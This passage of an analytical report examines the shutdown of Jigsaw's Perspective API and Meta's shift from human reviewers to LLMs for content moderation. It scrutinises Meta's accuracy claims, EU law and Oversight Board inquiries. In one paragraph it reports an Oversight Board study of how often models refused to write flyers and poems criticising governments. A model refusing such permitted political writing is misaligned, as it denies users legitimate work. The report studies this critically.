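Perspective, the detector that produced the rankings in the simulation, will run until 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and will not directly help users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

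Many organisations relied on Perspective, which was free and covered 18 languages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it, and publishers including the *New York Times* had built it into their comment systems. But it had faults that users could not repair. It processed only the first 501 characters of a text, which is enough for a tweet but not for a long news comment. Jigsaw also updated it without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored one set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way.

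After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score new posts with it or rerun it to check old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will allow some comparisons with its successors. They released identifiers instead of the texts, so researchers will have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

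None of the replacements they reviewed avoids all these problems. Detoxify, an open detector, covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Open models such as Llama Guard let users write their own policy, which makes each user responsible for the definition and for recording changes to it. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of online community software, users of its Perspective plugin were told to switch to LLM-based automation.

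Moving to a new detector requires human labels, because a threshold of 0.7 on Perspective may correspond to 0.4 or 0.9 on its replacement. Until 31 December, users can run both on the same labelled posts and compare the errors. The tweet identifiers, human labels and model scores published with the 2026 study allow a larger test of triage. Anyone who can still obtain the texts could check whether a replacement also puts half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. If finding half takes the top 6.4%, reviewers will have twice as many tweets to read.

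## Meta, 2025 to 2026: replacing human reviewers with AI

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is giving LLMs most of the review work that people did. The company says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, but some of its employees describe wrongful removals and poor handling of languages other than English. Neither account includes an error rate for hate speech.

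### New rules in January 2025

Before it moved to replace human reviewers with AI, Meta loosened its rules. On 7 January 2025 (Meta, 2026), it announced that it would allow more speech. It lifted restrictions on disputed topics such as immigration and replaced outside fact-checkers with notes written by users, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Oversight Board Is Worried Meta’s New Policies Will Harm Human Rights*. It also renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and began to permit some statements it had banned, such as claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill.

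Meta also focused its automated detection mainly on illegal content and the violations it considered most severe, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, it usually waited for a user to report the post. This was a reversal for Meta, which had once reported finding nearly all the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it. Waiting for reports works badly where nobody objects, such as in a private group whose members share the same hostility.

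In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75% since the changes. A company can achieve much of a drop like this by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then cuts removals to 300, 36 of them wrongly. It now makes 76% fewer mistakes, but the share of removals that are wrong has only dropped from 15% to 12%.

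In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Yet Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence in the first half of 2026 as steady in most areas and does not name hate speech among the exceptions. They could both be right, because Meta counts only violations of its current rules. Its figures exclude comments that the rules now allow, even if an outside group considers them hateful.

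### From early tests to nine tasks in ten

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would move to more advanced models "over the next few years" and use less human review wherever LLMs could do the work. Its only evidence was a test in which LLMs were better than both the existing software and human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

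On 19 March 2026, Meta published a fuller announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026). The company promised to deploy the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its current methods, and to rely less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, which supplies human moderators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

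In Meta's early results, the AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. None of these results concerned hate speech. Scams have features that hold in most countries, such as a false web address or a price that is too low, while the hostility in a comment may depend on a local joke.

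Meta claimed in the announcement that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can quickly adapt to regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. If so, they could do much of the work that context experts, such as the annotators in Myanmar and Chicago, were recruited for. Meta gave no test results for this. Processing a language is also much easier than judging insults in it well.

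The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees. Those affected included integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platforms, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, a network of groups concerned with internet rights. APC warns that the cuts will hurt most in countries where online abuse has already led to persecution offline.

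According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a June report in the Financial Times, LLMs had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Some headlines, including *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), applied that figure to staff instead of tasks. The share of staff replaced could be smaller, because if the remaining tenth of tasks are the hardest cases, they will take more than a tenth of the time.

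The Decoder, drawing on the same report, adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, many of which were made under rules that Meta abandoned in January 2025. Unless Meta excluded or relabelled the older decisions, it would be teaching the models two sets of rules at once. Results from Gemini also do not show how well Muse Spark works.

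In August, Reuters reported that Meta's plans for AI had gone well beyond moderation. In January, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers had drawn up Project OT, a scheme that explored cutting many teams by up to 60%, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Zuckerberg dropped a planned second wave of layoffs after employees protested and the AI produced disappointing results. The scheme covered the whole company, so those results may have come from AI agents that write code or run projects, and they are weak evidence about whether LLMs can moderate posts.

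### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who thought the change was going badly. Meta replied with its most general claim so far, which *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes in full. Meta said that in the latest tests the new systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content", and that they find 10% more actual violations.

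Meta's statement could be true whether the AI wrongly removes fewer posts than people do or more, depending on what counts as a mistake. Suppose that 1,200 posts break the rules, and that people correctly remove 900 of them and wrongly remove 100 that don't. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, the AI removes 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, so it is better in both respects. But a missed violation is also a mistake. People miss 300, so they make 400 mistakes, and the AI makes 13% fewer, or 348. Of those, 210 are missed violations and 138 are wrongful removals, which is 38% more wrongful removals than people make.

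The averages could also hide large differences between languages. In this invented example, the AI makes exactly 13% fewer mistakes overall.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 900,000 | 90,000 (10%) | 72,000 (8%) |
| Less used languages | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 15,000 (15%) |
| All languages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

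Speakers of the less used languages would face 50% more mistakes than before. The same could happen across types of content. Large gains on scams and nudity could outweigh a loss on hate speech in the overall result, particularly if hate speech made up a small part of the test.

In its statement, Meta also does not say who decided what counted as a mistake. The annotators in the Twitter study often disagreed about hateful tweets, so a 13% difference could easily depend on who supplied the correct answers. If senior staff supplied them by applying Meta's written policy, the test measured how closely people and models followed that policy. That is reasonable to measure, but someone who knew the local meaning of a phrase could have judged it correctly and still been marked wrong.

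It also matters which humans the AI is compared with. An outsourced reviewer who has seconds for each post and covers several countries is easier to outperform than a specialist who knows one of them. For most posts the outsourced reviewer is the realistic alternative to AI, so the comparison may be fair, but it would not show that the AI can replace a context expert.

### What Meta's regular reports add

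Meta also publishes "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 this was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision therefore seems to have stayed roughly level on Facebook and risen on Instagram while Meta was introducing the new systems. These figures are evidence against a collapse in moderation as a whole.

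But these figures are global averages over all types of content, so a brief failure barely affects them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a "very brief period" late in 2025. If wrongful removals doubled for one week of a 13-week quarter, precision for the quarter would fall from 90% to about 89.3%. A week of unusually frequent errors on posts about an election would hardly show in the average. Precision also doesn't measure how much hate Meta leaves up.

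The strongest published sign that LLMs have improved results on the platform is a fall in the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence. Part of the fall could come from the new way of measuring, especially if the models that measure prevalence miss the same kinds of posts as the models used for enforcement.

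Human measurement was also unsteady. Meta reported several increases in prevalence during 2025, including a rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook in the third quarter. It attributed them largely to better training for the reviewers who label its samples and to changes in how they work. The posts may not have become worse. Meta could check this by having its reviewers relabel the same set of posts each quarter.

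### What employees and outside monitors describe

Employees told the Guardian that moderation now depends on "skeleton teams". Accounts of the interviews differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 article, reports that groups have lost half or two-thirds of theirs. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed.

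The employees also said that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and that it is now harder for users to get a wrongful removal reversed. An insider similarly told the Financial Times in June that the models were still removing or quietly hiding harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms on Arabic dialects are also consistent with the employees' claim that the AI misses nuance outside English.

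But testimony of this kind doesn't show how often the AI is wrong. Employees who handle complaints see its mistakes but rarely see the posts it judged correctly, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reason to dislike the replacement. Their accounts are more useful for deciding where to look for errors. A sample of removals in a few languages, checked by people who live where those languages are spoken, would test the complaint directly.

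Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group can only record cases it learns about, so some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report. The figures also do not show how many takedowns were mistakes or whether they involved hate speech rules. Meta denies enforcing its rules according to political affiliation.

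Meta defines enforcement precision as a measure of content removals, and wrongful account bans are a separate problem. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the only way to appeal against a wrongful ban was often through more AI. Meta had said in March that people would keep "a key role" in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts.

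### Trusted Partners

Meta already had a way to consult context experts. Its Trusted Partner programme gives several hundred civil society organisations around the world a special channel for reporting dangerous posts and accounts. The partners know local politics and languages and are often in touch with the people under threat, so they can explain why a phrase that looks harmless is a call to violence.

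Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and was itself a partner, reviewed the programme in *Safety at Stake* (2023). The review drew on accounts from 24 partners, many of whom had waited weeks or months for an answer to urgent reports. Partners in Ukraine generally got a response within 72 hours, while reports about the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, could go unanswered for months. Meta objected that such a small sample did not give a full or accurate picture. The sample cannot show the average wait across the programme, but the contrast suggests that Meta could respond quickly when it prioritised a crisis.

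The programme also shows that an organisation can recruit context experts and still waste their knowledge. A partner's report of a new threat is of little use if nobody reads it until the following month. Like the annotators in Myanmar, the partners depend on others to act, because they can report a post but cannot remove it.

It is unclear whether response times have improved since 2023. Meta's March 2026 announcement does not mention the partners or explain who handles their reports now. Automation could help, since an LLM can read reports in any major language within seconds and pass urgent ones to a person. It could also make things worse if the model rejects a report for the same reason it missed the reported post. Meta could show which has happened by publishing the typical response time for each country and the share of reports that led to action.

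### The reviewers' side

Human review injures some of the people who do it. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. Most of the cases were severe. The moderators had worked for Sama, an outsourcing company, and had watched killings and sexual abuse as part of the job. The diagnoses are serious evidence of harm, but they do not show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, because all of those diagnosed were involved in legal action against Meta and Sama and there was no comparison group. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a claim on behalf of more than 11,000 current and former moderators.

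The Kenyan cases have moved slowly. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging among other things that Sama had fired him for trying to organise a union. More than 180 moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that the cases could go ahead. Settlement talks had broken down in late 2023, and a ruling expected in February 2026 was postponed without a new date, according to Zeale.

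These injuries are a good reason to automate the review of graphic images and video, and Meta names "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better suited to technology. The case for automating hate speech review is less clear. Most hate speech is less shocking than a video of a murder, and judging it more often depends on context. But it still harms readers, as the Swiss students' desensitisation suggests, and it may hurt most when the reader belongs to the group under attack. Members of targeted groups who are recruited as context experts would have to read abuse of their own group as part of their job.

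Automation also moves some of the harm to the people who label the material a model learns from. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 investigation by *Time*, which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for labelling some of the most extreme content used to train an early version of ChatGPT. Harmful work may also have been someone's only income. Early in 2026 Meta ended another contract with Sama, for annotation, and more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi lost their jobs. Meta said Sama had failed to meet its standards and did not cite automation as the reason.

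The work may become harder for the reviewers who remain. Meta plans to reserve people for "the most sensitive and difficult areas of enforcement". Someone who used to see an occasional disturbing post among long runs of spam could now see mostly disturbing posts. Shorter shifts and better psychological care would reduce the harm, and Meta could more easily afford them with fewer reviewers.

### What EU law requires

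The EU's Digital Services Act allows platforms to remove posts automatically and requires human involvement mainly when someone complains. If a platform removes a post, suspends an account or rejects a report, the person affected has at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automation. Handling appeals only with AI, as Constantin describes, would therefore break EU law. Users in most other countries have no such right.

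The Act requires "supervision" but does not specify how long a person must spend on a complaint, or whether they must read the post or know the country it came from. An employee who approved a hundred of an LLM's recommendations in an hour might count as supervising them. The Act also does not help people who never complain, perhaps because they do not expect to win.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states, and those people's qualifications and linguistic expertise. For each language, they must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Meta's claim of 13% lacks these details. Meta has moved its own integrity reports from quarterly to half-yearly to match the schedule of the EU reports.

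As Wei and colleagues pointed out, the Act does not define accuracy, so a platform could publish a flattering measure. Suppose it wrongly removes 1,000 out of 10,000 posts, 200 of the people who posted them complain, and 150 win. If the platform counts only the decisions it reversed, it can report an error rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 10%. The Act also sets no minimum number of reviewers for any language, and the language breakdown leaves out Arabic and Burmese, which are not official languages of any member state. The platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could ask for a random sample of automatic decisions, including posts that the system left up, and have speakers of each language label the sample.

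The Act also provides for "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise in finding illegal content. National regulators appoint them, and platforms must give their reports priority. This makes them harder to ignore than Meta's Trusted Partners, whose position depends on the company. But the priority covers only illegal content, and the Act sets no deadline in hours or days.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

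The Oversight Board, a panel of experts set up by Meta, can overrule the company on individual posts but can only make recommendations about its systems. Oversight Board (2024) warned that automation "amplifies human error", because systems trained on biased data repeat that bias in rapid decisions, with little chance for a person to step in.

The Board nevertheless welcomed much of the March 2026 plan. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that it could reduce wrongful removals and harm to reviewers, give users clearer explanations, and improve moderation in languages with few digital resources. They also wrote that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including results for different cultures and conflict zones, and to audit real performance regularly and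 use the findings in "human-in-the-loop" retraining. The Swiss team recommended similar upkeep, but the Board offered no new measurement to show that it works.

The Oversight Board published its first test of LLMs, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, in July 2026. The Board asked models from five companies, including Meta, to write flyers and poems criticising governments, and compared how often they refused. A model that refuses to write a critical poem might still leave one up when a user posts it, so these results don't show how well the models would moderate content.

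The Oversight Board began researching moderation with LLMs in the autumn. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, it asks the public how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which cases should go to a person, how well the models handle low-resource languages, and how outsiders could audit them. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to use what it learns to write guidance for the whole industry. It has not yet published findings. With that access it could find results that Meta's averages don't show, but readers can check its conclusions only if Meta lets it publish the figures behind them.

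One response, from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes a post that could be used to test the system. It is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the caption "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so a model has to combine the picture, the number and the pun to understand the post. Some current models may well manage this, since people have explained this code online many times, but a code that appeared last week in Amharic would be a harder test.

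Another proposal is to depend less on a few companies' models. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that most platforms adapt the same few base models, so if one model misreads a dialect, many platforms can repeat the error. It points to smaller models that communities in Africa, Asia and Latin America have built for their own languages, and reports that they perform comparably to larger models on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Neither task requires a model to decide whether a post attacks a protected group, so somebody would still have to test these models on local hate speech.
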